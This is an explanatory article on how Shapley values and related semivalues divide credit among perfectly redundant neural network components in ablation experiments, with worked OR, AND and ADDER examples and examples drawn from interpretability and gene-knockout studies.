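# How Shapley values divide credit between perfectly redundant network components

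## When are two components perfectly redundant?

The Shapley value is a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s. Machine-learning researchers now use it to divide credit among the parts of a neural network, as part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a trained network produces its outputs. Dividing credit is awkward when two parts duplicate each other. If either part is enough to produce a behaviour, removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the behaviour. In the simplest such case, the Shapley value gives each part half the credit. Whether that split misleads someone who wants to know the mechanism depends on the exact meaning of "redundant", which researchers define by experiments that switch parts of a network off.

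### Components and the ablation table

A component is any part of a network that an experimenter can switch off separately. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the usual components are attention heads, which carry information from one word position to another, and MLP blocks, which process the information at each position. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) explains that each head or block reads from a shared channel called the residual stream, computes something, and adds its output back to the stream, where any later component can read it. One can instead treat the individual neurons in each MLP block as the components, which greatly increases their number. The models Li and Subramani studied have between 234 and 1,188 heads and blocks, but between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

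Switching a component off is called ablation. The experimenter runs the network but replaces the component's output with something uninformative: zero, an average over many inputs, or its value on a different input. The rest of the network keeps its weights. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), which brought the Shapley value to large image-recognition networks, did no retraining after an ablation, partly because retraining for every combination of components would take far too much computation.

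For any subset S of a set N of n components, v(S) is the behaviour's score when the components in S are intact and the rest of N is ablated. The score might be accuracy or the model's confidence in the right answer. The ablation table lists v(S) for every subset S. Game theorists would call this table a "game" and the components its players.

The table has 2ⁿ rows, which is manageable for three components but not for a whole model. GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, has 144 attention heads, so a table of all its heads would have about 2 × 10⁴³ rows. Researchers therefore either sample rows or restrict N to a few components and leave the rest of the network running normally. Restricting N can make two components look interchangeable when a table that included a third component would show that they aren't.

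The change in score from adding component i to a set S that lacks it is i's marginal contribution to S:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

The marginal contribution of i can depend heavily on S, the set of other components left intact. When every other component is intact, it is the leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N without i), which an experimenter measures by ablating i alone. When every other component is ablated, it is the standalone effect, v({i}) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set.

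### The Shapley value and its axioms

The Shapley value uses all the marginal contributions. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time, in some order, until all are intact. Note how much the score changes when component i comes back. Then do this for every possible order and take the average:

φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [ v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ) ]

The sum runs over all n! orders, and Pᵢ is the set of components that come before i in the order at hand.

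Shapley's reason for choosing this average was axiomatic. As Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, restate his result, it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- Efficiency: the values of all the components add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole gap between the intact network and the fully ablated one.
- Symmetry: two components that make the same marginal contribution to every set containing neither of them get the same value.
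- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of two other scores, each component's value is the same weighted sum of its values on those two.
- Null player: a component whose marginal contribution is always zero gets zero.

Efficiency follows from the ordering form. Within a single order, the score changes in steps from v(∅) to v(N), and each step belongs to one component, so the steps add up to v(N) − v(∅). Averaging over orders preserves this total. Because Shapley values are linear, an experimenter can compute them for each prompt and then average them, which gives the same result as computing them once from the averaged table.

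Ghorbani and Zou's experiments suggest that ranking components by Shapley value identifies the ones that matter. They estimated the values of the 17,216 filters (the components of a convolutional image network) in Inception-v3 by sampling orders of the filters. Ablating the ten filters with the highest values cut the model's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and ablating the top twenty cut it to 8%, while ablating twenty random filters made no difference. Because the experiments ablated the top filters as a group, they don't show whether any two of them do the same job.

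### A definition, and the OR, AND and ADDER tables

Two components i and j are perfectly redundant if, for every set S of the other components,

v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {i, j})

The equation means that having either component alone gives the same score as having both, whichever other components are intact. Each therefore has a leave-one-out effect of zero. Two components that never affect the score also satisfy the equation, so the interesting case is where losing both changes the score for at least one S.

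The definition concerns only scores, so i and j can be perfectly redundant even if they compute different things, or compute the same thing in different ways.

With just two components there are four rows to fill in, and three patterns come up again and again.

| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only component 1 intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only component 2 intact | 1 | 0 | 1 |
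| Both intact | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Standalone effect of each | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The OR game is the clearest case of perfect redundancy because either component is enough on its own. In the AND game, both components are needed. In the ADDER game, each component contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present. Swapping the two components leaves the values unchanged in all three games, so this symmetry alone doesn't show that components are redundant.

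The names AND, OR and ADDER follow *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which defines them as gates inside a network. Those gates join several sending components to one receiving component, whereas the tables above concern the final score. The two coincide when the receiver feeds directly into the output, as Chen and colleagues assume in their analysis; further gates in between would complicate the comparison. Chen and colleagues also treat as negligible the small change that removing one input of an OR gate may cause in practice. The definition used here describes an ideal case in which that change is exactly zero.

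The bottom two rows of the table explain a practical lesson from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). Patching means overwriting a component's output with the value it had on another prompt. Noising patches a value from a corrupted prompt into a healthy run to damage it, while denoising patches a healthy value into a corrupted run to repair it. Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate and misses both inputs of an OR gate; denoising does the reverse. Noising is a version of the leave-one-out test. Denoising resembles the standalone test but is easier to pass, because the patched-in value comes from a run in which every earlier component was working, whereas a component standing alone in the ablation table receives ablated inputs.

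### The three-component example

Measuring both effects is not enough to detect redundancy, as a slightly larger example shows. Suppose a behaviour occurs if component A and at least one of components B1 and B2 are intact. A might supply a piece of information that B1 and B2 can each turn into an output.

| Intact components | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A | 0 |
| B1 | 0 |
| B2 | 0 |
| A, B1 | 1 |
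| A, B2 | 1 |
| B1, B2 | 0 |
| A, B1, B2 | 1 |

B1 and B2 are perfectly redundant. With A ablated, having B1, B2 or both gives 0; with A intact, all three options give 1. B1's leave-one-out effect is zero because B2 can replace it, and its standalone effect is zero because it has no effect without A. Someone who ran only these two easy tests would conclude that B1 does nothing. But adding B1 when A is intact and B2 is ablated raises the result from 0 to 1, which is B1's only non-zero marginal contribution.

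For each order in which the components are returned, the ordering procedure gives the whole point to the component that completes a working set. In the order A, B1, B2, the score jumps when B1 is returned, so the point goes to B1. In the order A, B2, B1 it goes to B2, and in the order B1, A, B2 it goes to A.

### Indirect object identification

Much of the evidence on redundancy in real language models comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", the name that appears only once. They traced this behaviour to a circuit, the subset of components responsible for it, made up of 26 attention heads. The circuit ends with three name-mover heads, numbered 9.6, 9.9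 and 10.0 by layer and position, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Backup heads take on this role when an experimenter ablates the name-movers.

The main score on IOI is the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw number a model assigns to a possible next word before it converts these numbers into probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) translates a difference of 3.5 into odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name.

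Wang and colleagues doubt that training would select for perfectly redundant modules. They consider redundancy more likely when looking at only a subtask or a narrow slice of the model's intended inputs, such as IOI. For example, two heads may be interchangeable on sentences about Mary and John but behave differently on other inputs.

### Dependence on the score

Redundancy also depends on what one measures. Suppose two heads each add 2 logits in favour of the right name, and the wrong name starts out a shade less than 1 logit ahead, so that a push of 1 logit is enough for the right answer. Here is the same pair of heads on two scores:

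| Intact heads | Logits added | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| first only | 2 | 1 |
| second only | 2 | 1 |
| both | 4 | 1 |

The same two heads form an ADDER in the logit table and an OR in the right-or-wrong table. In a harder sentence, where the wrong name was 3 logits ahead without either head, the right-or-wrong table would have been an AND. The pattern is different again for probability, where the second head adds less than half as much as the first. If the only candidates are the two names, the right one has a probability of about 27% with neither head, 73% with one and 95% with both.

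Averaging over prompts can hide all this. If half the sentences are easy and need only 1 logit, and the other half are hard and need 3, the average accuracy is 0 with neither head, 0.5 with either one and 1 with both. This is a perfect ADDER table, although no single sentence has one. Averages can mislead in practice too. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit reproduces the model's behaviour well on average but poorly on many individual prompts.

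Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a right answer. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on the same task, counting a success only when the right name is the model's actual next word. Some of the gap may come from different prompts, but the second criterion is stricter, since another word can rank above both names. A stricter criterion leaves less of the surplus that made the two heads above look redundant.

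Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous scores for exploration, and trust logit difference most. They warn that a right-or-wrong score can make a real contributor look unimportant because it isn't enough by itself to cross the threshold. They accept accuracy for checking a finished hypothesis, since whether the model gets the answer right is often what one cares about. That division seems sensible for redundancy. The OR in the example correctly describes the model's robustness, since the model still gets the answer right when either head is removed alone. But it doesn't show that the second head is idle, because each head contributes 2 logits on every run.

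### Dependence on the ablation method

The other hidden choice is what to substitute for a component's output. Wang and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary value, and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant offset. Suppose two heads carry the same information and later components rely on both offsets. Zeroing either head then does damage even though the other still supplies the information, so the table shows no redundancy. Replacing the head's output with its average preserves the offset, so the damage disappears and the table becomes an OR.

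The opposite error is also possible, because average ablation can hide redundancy. Replacing a head's output with its average removes the information that varies between prompts and keeps whatever is constant. If two heads both signal that the next word should be a name, and the next word is a name in every prompt, then average-ablating both heads leaves the signal in place, and every row of the table has the same score. Zero ablation of the same heads could reveal an OR.

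Miller and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy transformer with a known algorithm. It computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's, and one of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The connection is essential under zero ablation, but replacing its value with the value from another input changes nothing, so it is left out of the circuit. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly determines what the task is. On IOI, zero ablation is appropriate if the experimenter wants to include the mechanism for deciding to output a name at all, while replacing values with averages is appropriate for studying only how the model picks between names.

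In trained models, the choice of ablation method can make a large difference. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes an algorithm that prunes a network's connections one by one, keeping those whose ablation has an effect above a set threshold. On a task about completing Python documentation, with the same threshold, it kept 98 connections when it substituted values from corrupted prompts and 177 when it substituted zeros. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with averages, but those conclusions were broad comparisons of how much accuracy falls when whole circuits are ablated. Perfect redundancy requires scores to be exactly equal, so a small change of method can break it even when broad comparisons still hold.

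## Why does each redundant component get half the credit?

In the OR game, either of two components is enough for a score of 1, and the two can be restored in either order. Whichever component is restored first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each component comes first in one of the two orders, so it earns 1 in that order and 0 in the other, which averages to 1/2.

For any table with two components, the ordering formula comes down to

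φ₁ = ½ × [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

The first bracket is the standalone effect and the second is the leave-one-out effect, so the Shapley value is the midpoint of the two. In the OR game these effects are 1 and 0, so each component gets 1/2. This half point is an average that no single switch produces, since turning component 1 on or off changes the score by one point when component 2 is off and by zero when component 2 is intact.

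### The half as a correction for double counting

The same number comes out of a formula for the table. Let x₁ be 1 if component 1 is intact and 0 if it isn't, and likewise for x₂. The OR table is then

v = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

The first two terms give each component a full point for what it can do alone. When both components are intact, these terms add up to 2, which is one more than the actual score, so the last term subtracts the extra point.

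Every ablation table has exactly one formula of this kind, with a coefficient for each subset of components. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, used such formulas to analyse gene knockouts. They call the coefficients dividends, and describe each one as the incremental importance of its subset. The Shapley value splits every dividend equally among the components in its term:

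φᵢ = Σ a(T) / |T|

Here a(T) is the dividend of subset T, |T| is the number of components in T, and the sum runs over all subsets that contain i. The rule follows from the four axioms. In a table with only one term, the components outside the term never matter, so they get zero. Those inside it are interchangeable, so they share the total equally. Linearity then lets us add up each component's shares across the terms.

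In the OR game, each component gets 1 from its own term and half of the shared −1, which leaves 1/2. Each component also gets 1/2 in the AND game, where the only term is a shared +1, and in an ADDER game with a total of 1, where each component contributes 1/2 on its own and there is no shared term.

| | Own term | Shared term | Half of the shared term | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | −1 | −½ | ½ |
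| ADDER with total 1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| AND | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

Symmetry requires the two components' Shapley values to be equal, and efficiency requires them to add up to 1, so each is 1/2. The score s that one component achieves alone doesn't affect this result. In the OR game s is 1, in the ADDER game it is 1/2 and in the AND game it is 0, but even if s were 5 or −3, each value would still be 1/2. A reader who sees only the values (1/2, 1/2) therefore can't tell whether ablating one component would do no damage, half the damage or all of it.

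### Why OR and AND always come out alike

There is a more general reason for the match between OR and AND, and it applies to tables of any size. Every table v has a dual, v*:

v*(S) = v(N) − v(N without S)

The original game measures the gain from restoring a set of components S to a fully ablated network, while the dual game measures the loss from ablating S in an otherwise intact network. In the OR game, ablating one component causes no loss and ablating both causes a loss of 1, so its dual is an AND game.

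A table and its dual always have the same Shapley values. Take an order in which the set S comes before component i. In the dual, i's marginal contribution to S is

v*(S ∪ {i}) − v*(S) = v(N without S) − v(N without S ∪ {i})

The right-hand side is i's marginal contribution, in the original table, to all the components that come after it in the order, which are the ones that come before it in the reversed order. Every order has a reverse, and the Shapley value weights all orders equally, so the two averages are identical.

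Ghorbani and Zou's sampling procedure starts with the intact network and removes filters one by one in a random order. Because of the equality, it estimates the same values as it would by building the network up from nothing.

In the three-component example, the behaviour requires A and at least one of B1 and B2. The dual swaps "and" with "or", so the behaviour requires either A alone or both B1 and B2. Ablating A removes the behaviour in the original but not in the dual. B1 and B2 can replace each other in the original, but in the dual B1 has no effect without B2. These very different mechanisms have the same Shapley values.

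### What a copy does to everyone else's credit

Those values come from averaging over the six orders in which A, B1 and B2 can return. In the two orders where A returns first, the next component completes a working set and gets the point, so B1 and B2 get one point each. In the other four, at least one of the B's is already there when A returns, so A gets the point. A therefore gets 4/6, or 2/3, and B1 and B2 get 1/6 each. The formula gives the same values. With a, b₁ and b₂ as the on-off variables, v = ab₁ + ab₂ − ab₁b₂, so A gets ½ + ½ − ⅓ and B1 gets ½ − ⅓.

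B1 and B2 still get equal credit, but their total is now only 1/3. If B2 did not exist, A and B1 would form an AND game and get 1/2 each. Adding B2, a perfect copy of B1, therefore raises A's credit from 1/2 to 2/3, even though A does the same thing as before. It also lowers the total credit for B1's job from 1/2 to 1/3.

With k interchangeable B's, A earns the point unless it comes before all of them. Each of the k + 1 components is equally likely to come first, so A comes first with probability 1/(k + 1). A therefore gets k/(k + 1), and the B's split the remaining 1/(k + 1) equally, so each gets 1/(k(k + 1)).

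| Copies of B | A | Each copy | All copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 10/11 | 1/110 | 1/11 |

Copying B can raise A's credit, lower it or leave it unchanged. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, worked out the general case for models whose input features share credit for a prediction. Before the copy, A's value is the average of its marginal contributions with B absent and with B present. After the copy, the weights on these are 1/3 and 2/3, because some version of B is now more likely to arrive before A. A gains credit if it contributes more with B than without, as in the running example. If the contributions of A and B simply add, A's credit stays the same. If A is a substitute for B, copying B lowers A's credit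 from 1/2 to 1/3, because there are now three substitutes.

Kumar and colleagues intended this as a criticism. A model that takes A, B and a duplicate of B makes the same predictions on all real data as one that takes only A and B. Yet B's credit in the smaller model differs from both B's credit in the larger one and the combined credit of B and its duplicate. They imagine two fairness audits, one of which includes a harmless-looking feature that perfectly tracks a sensitive one. The two audits would assign different amounts of influence to the same features, even though the function is effectively the same.

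The same problem arises in networks because the experimenter decides what counts as a component. If B1 and B2 are neurons in the same MLP block, A gets 1/2 of the credit when the experimenter ablates the whole block and 2/3 when the experimenter ablates the neurons separately. If a hundred interchangeable neurons did B's job, A would get 100/101. A statement like "this head has two thirds of the credit" therefore means little without the list of components the experimenter used.

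### The case against the equal split

Researchers have mostly debated symmetry for input features. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) call the axiom a reasonable first expectation, but object that it spreads importance evenly over redundant features when a sparser explanation might be more useful. Their main example is a feature that fully determines another. Someone who knows which feature is the cause might want to give it all the credit and the effect none, which symmetry forbids. They propose dropping the axiom and favouring some orders over others, but this raises the question of which component should come first.

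Equal credit can hide which of two redundant inputs a network relies on more. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Two of its inputs, marital status and relationship (a category such as "husband"), overlap so much that one can almost be inferred from the other. They then computed Shapley values in two ways. When they filled in missing features without regard to the known ones, the results showed that the network depended more on marital status than on relationship. When they used values that fitted the known ones, the two features got equal credit. They consider the second result correct because it accounts for the correlation, but it doesn't show that the network relies more on marital status.

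This objection applies less to ablation than it might seem. Ablation resembles the first method, because it removes a component's output regardless of whether another component carries the same information. Suppose B1 and B2 carry identical information but nothing downstream reads B2. The second method could give them equal credit, but B2 gets zero in the ablation table because switching it on never changes anything.

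Shapley values also handle the case where one component causes the other's activity. Suppose B2 only relays what it reads from B1, and the output can use either. B1 alone is then enough to sustain the behaviour, but B2 alone isn't, because ablating B1 removes its source. The table therefore gives B1 a value of 1 and B2 a value of 0, which is the result Frye and colleagues wanted, without any change to the axioms. Two components get equal credit as perfectly redundant only if each can sustain the behaviour with the other ablated. Part of the objection still stands, because the table has the same entries even if only one of them produces the behaviour in the intact network and the other is an unused backup.

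Kumar and colleagues raise a different objection, more about explanation than causation. They borrow an example in which beetles with either of two mutations grow unusually long wings at certain temperatures. Even when people know which mutation a beetle has, they tend to mention the temperature when explaining its long wings, since neither mutation would have had any effect without it. Kumar and colleagues argue that dividing credit for the outcome among the temperature and the two mutations conflicts with this preference.

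The beetle has the same structure as the three-component example, with temperature as A. If long wings score 1 and normal wings 0, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking matches what people say, but the values themselves don't measure necessity. If only one mutation existed, temperature would be exactly as necessary as before, yet its value would fall from 2/3 to 1/2.

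Each marginal contribution explains one contrast, between the score with i intact and the score without it. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the average over all these contrasts is a sensible summary, since people find some contrasts much more relevant than others. In the running example, "B1 matters if A is there and B2 isn't" completely describes B1's role. The average, 1/6, doesn't convey this, because many other patterns would give the same number.

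Some critics question whether every row of the table should count. *Feature Importance* (2023) points out that the axioms come from dividing proceeds among players, and finds it unclear why a feature's importance should depend on every possible submodel. This objection has some force for networks. In a random order, i is equally likely to have any number of components before it, so half the weight in a table of GPT-2 small's 144 heads falls on networks with at most 71 of the other 143 heads intact, which never occurred in training. Kumar and colleagues similarly object that, for input features, the method gives the model combinations that no real example contains. They cite work in which researchers exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated on real data but behaved differently on the artificial combinations, so the explanations looked fair.

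Linearity has critics too. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the rule that null players get nothing. Their example is a model that multiplies its inputs together, where each input averages zero. Knowing all the inputs but one gives no better prediction than knowing none, so the table is an AND over all of them. Every input gets the same credit, even if one is a hundred times larger than another. The equal split here comes from an extreme case of the opposite of redundancy.

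In the most recent form of this criticism, Zheng and Raskutti's *MinShap* (2026) separates attribution, which measures how much a feature contributes, from selection, which determines whether one could do without it. Their example is a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome, with fresh noise at each step. Once X₃ is known, X₁ and X₂ add no information about the outcome. They still have Shapley values of 2/6 and 5/6, compared with 11/6 for X₃, because they are informative in the orders where they come before X₃. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) likewise warns that positive values for irrelevant variables undermine the use of Shapley values for choosing features, and hence for scientific discovery.

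Zheng and Raskutti's remedy is to use a feature's smallest marginal contribution instead of the average. If this minimum is zero, the feature is redundant. They prove that the test works if a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set, a condition they call null monotonicity. They suggest that the method could also apply to attention heads and other network parts, given suitable assumptions about how those parts combine.

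An AND table breaks that condition. In the running example, A adds nothing to an empty network but adds a full point once B1 is there. Its minimum is therefore zero, and the test would label it redundant even though it is the one component the behaviour can't do without. In the OR game, both components correctly have a minimum of zero, since either can be removed, but a researcher who discarded everything with a minimum of zero would discard both and lose the behaviour. The equal split gives both components positive credit, which at least shows that discarding both could affect the behaviour.

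### The case for it

One argument for symmetry is that if B1 and B2 are perfectly redundant, swapping their labels leaves every row of the table the same. Giving B1 more credit than B2 therefore requires a reason from outside the table, such as knowledge of which one acts first. Without such a reason, an unequal split would reflect only the order in which somebody numbered the components. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, which uses Shapley values to study a small network that plays an arcade game, states the axiom that changing the labels of functionally interchangeable elements should not change their contributions.

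Efficiency matters because without it, the credit assigned to the components may not sum to the behaviour being explained. The Shapley values total 1 in both the OR and AND games, which matches the behaviour. In the OR game, the leave-one-out effects total 0 and the standalone effects total 2, and these totals are reversed in the AND game.

This matters most when a researcher uses the shares in a further calculation. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) divide the importance of an attention head among its three channels: the query (what the head is looking for), the key (where it finds a match) and the value (the content it copies). They run each head with all eight combinations of channels from a normal prompt and a contrasting one, which is few enough to compute the Shapley values exactly. On the IOI task, the query accounted for most of the importance of name-mover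 heads, and the key accounted for most of the importance of heads that route information. Saurez and colleagues use these shares as weights when they trace importance back through the network, and stress that the shares add up to the head's total. If leave-one-out effects were used as weights instead, two redundant channels would both get zero weight.

The best argument for giving each component half the credit is probably that it keeps redundant components from being overlooked. If ablation never improves the score, every marginal contribution is zero or positive. The Shapley value gives each of them some weight, so a component gets zero only if ablating it makes no difference, whatever else has been ablated. The leave-one-out effect, however, is zero for both members of every perfectly redundant pair. Suppose that either of two components is enough to make a model produce some dangerous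 output. An auditor who ablated components one at a time would clear both, but both would have positive Shapley values, so an auditor who used those would know to ablate the two together.

The guarantee depends on ablation never improving performance. Ghorbani and Zou defend the Shapley formula with an example of two neurons that improve performance when both are present or both absent, and harm it when only one is present. The formula does take all these cases into account, as they say, but it can still give both neurons a value of zero. If the score is 1 with both or neither and 0 with just one, each neuron contributes −1 when added first and +1 when added second, which averages to zero. A researcher who looked only at the values would wrongly conclude that neither neuron affects performance.

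Critics also say that Shapley values have no tangible meaning. *Feature Importance* asks what a Shapley value of 7.2 is supposed to mean, and *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* repeats the complaint. But the values do have a tangible meaning when a behaviour is either present or absent and ablation can only destroy it. If the components fail one after another in random order, a component's Shapley value is the probability that its failure ends the behaviour. In the OR game, both components are equally likely to fail last, so each gets half the credit.

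On this reading, it also makes sense that copying B raises A's credit. With more copies of B, the behaviour is more likely to end because A fails, so A's value moves closer to 1 as the single point of failure. The Shapley value therefore seems reasonable as a measure of vulnerability, but it is less suitable as an account of the mechanism. Attention heads don't fail in random order, and few people who ask how a model picks the right name are asking about such failures. The pair's combined credit of 1/3 is also easy to misread, because ablating B1 and B2 together lowers the score by the full point, as much as ablating A does.

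### Shapley values for lesioned brains and networks

The practical history of this defence began in neuroscience. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA). The experimenter damages many combinations of parts, measures performance after each, and treats the results as an ablation table. Keinan and colleagues tried the method on a computer model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, an eel-like fish, and on experiments in which researchers temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling them.

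Redundancy was one of the motives for the method. Kaufman and colleagues, who extended it to genes a year later, note that most studies in biology had damaged one element at a time and often saw little effect. In genetics, they attribute this to duplicate genes, alternative pathways and overlapping functions. They studied five yeast genes involved in DNA repair and scored each combination of knockouts by how many colonies survived ultraviolet light, relative to unmodified yeast. The laboratory had measured 21 of the 32 possible combinations, and a statistical model predicted the other 11. When tested on measured combinations that they had held back, the model explained 79.6% of the variance.

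Two genes, RAD18 and REV3, came out as the most important. Kaufman and colleagues also computed the dividends and kept only the largest, which left this formula for survival:

RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3 × RAD24 + 0.15 REV3 × ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24 × ELG1)

Each gene's name stands for 1 if the gene is intact and 0 if it isn't. Splitting every term equally among its genes gives RAD18 a Shapley value of 0.425, REV3 0.247, RAD24 0.185 and ELG1 0.143. The formula also shows how the genes interact, which can't be worked out from the Shapley values alone. RAD18 appears in every term, so the other genes contribute nothing without it. All the coefficients are positive, so the genes reinforce each other and none of the remaining terms indicates redundancy. RAD24 and ELG1 each contribute something with RAD18 even when REV3 is missing. From this, Kaufman and colleagues inferred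 that at least one more enzyme of the kind REV3 encodes must take part in the repair, and they named a candidate.

The same paper reanalysed experiments on *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, in which researchers had destroyed sensory neurons with a laser and tested how well the worm found its way to various chemicals. Eight pairs of neurons give 256 combinations, but there were only 31 measurements. The statistical model supplied the rest and explained between 65% and 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical. One pair, ASE, mattered most for all the chemicals. Another pair, ASH, had a negative value, meaning that the worm did better on average without it. So real tables can contain components whose removal helps, and in such tables a value near zero does not prove that a component is irrelevant. With so few rows measured, the results also depend heavily on the model's predictions. Redundancy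 shows up only in the rows where both substitutes are missing, and if nobody has measured those rows, the analysis has to use predicted values for them.

Artificial networks don't have this obstacle, because the experimenter can ablate any combination of components. The main limit is computation, which Ghorbani and Zou reduced in two ways. They stopped removing filters in a given order once the network's performance had fallen below a threshold, and they concentrated their sampling on filters whose place among the top 100 was still uncertain. On SqueezeNet, an image network with 2,976 filters, plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while their method needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The two sets of values agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.988.

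They also used the values to find the few filters most responsible for a face-recognition model's biased predictions about Black women. Ablating those filters reduced the disparity without much loss of overall accuracy. But a list of the top filters can miss redundant ones, which rank lower the larger their group is. If ten interchangeable filters perform some function worth 1 point, each gets 0.1 points. A filter that adds 0.2 points by itself ranks above all ten, though ablating the ten together would do five times as much damage.

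*Multidimensional Game-Theoretic Attribution of Function of Neural Units* (Dixit, 2025) applies MSA to much larger systems, including Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters. The paper computes a separate Shapley value for every element of the output, such as each pixel of a generated image, so each component gets a map of its contributions. Earlier work scored only the model's overall performance, with a single number.

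Such maps can distinguish components that a single score cannot, such as two that contribute equally to different parts of an image. They don't help with perfect redundancy. If two components are interchangeable for every pixel, symmetry gives them equal credit at each pixel, so their maps are identical. Two components that work only together at every pixel would also have identical maps.

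## Do Banzhaf values and other semivalues do better?

The Shapley value weights every order equally, but some other ways of averaging an ablation table give a redundant component more or less than half the credit. These alternatives have mostly been used in data valuation, where the components are training examples and the score is the accuracy of a model trained on a subset of them. The same formulas apply to attention heads.

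### Averages weighted by set size

Let mᵢ(s) be component i's average marginal contribution to sets of exactly s other components. A semivalue is a weighted average of these numbers:

ψᵢ = p₀ mᵢ(0) + p₁ mᵢ(1) + … + pₙ₋₁ mᵢ(n − 1)

Every component uses the same weights, which are nonnegative and add up to 1. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) interprets them as the probabilities of drawing each set size at random. The Shapley value makes every size equally likely, so each weight is 1/n. Setting p₀ to 1 gives the standalone effect, and setting pₙ₋₁ to 1 gives the leave-one-out effect.

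The Banzhaf value is the average of component i's marginal contributions to all 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets of other components. It therefore gives every set equal weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every set size equal weight. Medium-sized sets far outnumber very small and very large ones, so most of the Banzhaf weight falls on the middle sizes. John Banzhaf proposed the measure in 1964 to study voting power, though *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) traces it to Lionel Penrose in 1946.

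In *Value Theory Without Efficiency* (1979, published in a journal in 1981), Dubey, Neyman and Weber dropped efficiency but kept the rest of what Shapley's axioms imply, including that no component gets a negative value if restoring components never lowers the score. They proved that the only values meeting these conditions are weighted averages of the form above, and that the Shapley value is the only efficient one. They saw efficiency as natural for fair division, whereas semivalues describe "the prospects of playing different roles in a game". Someone studying a mechanism has no proceeds to divide, so they may not need efficiency.

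Dubey and colleagues' main theorem also describes the weights using a number t between 0 and 1. Each of the other components is kept intact with probability t, and we record how much the score changes when i is restored. Any semivalue that applies consistently to tables of every size corresponds to a rule for picking t. For the Shapley value, t is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, while for the Banzhaf value it is always 1/2.

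### OR and AND under other weights

With two components, a component can join only the empty set or the other component, so every semivalue takes the form

ψ₁ = p₀ × (standalone effect) + p₁ × (leave-one-out effect)

In the OR game the standalone effect is 1 and the leave-one-out effect is 0, so each component scores p₀. In the AND game each scores p₁. The Banzhaf value gives both sets equal weight, so p₀ and p₁ are both 1/2. It therefore agrees with the Shapley value on every two-component table, and both values give the components the same scores in the OR game as in the AND game.

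The same problem affects larger tables whenever the weights are symmetric, meaning that pₛ = pₙ₋₁₋ₛ for every s. The dual table turns OR into AND, and i's marginal contribution to a set S in the dual equals its original marginal contribution to the set of all other components outside S. If S has s members, that other set has n − 1 − s, so computing a semivalue on the dual is the same as computing it on the original with the weights in reverse order. Reversing symmetric weights doesn't change them, so the table and its dual get the same scores. Shapley weights are symmetric because they are all equal, and Banzhaf weights are symmetric because there are as many sets of s other components as sets of n − 1 − s.

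Asymmetric weights distinguish some tables from their duals. In a table whose entry is 1 when more than s components are intact and 0 otherwise, each component makes a difference only when it joins exactly s others, so its score is pₛ. In the dual its score is pₙ₋₁₋ₛ, so the scores differ whenever those two weights differ.

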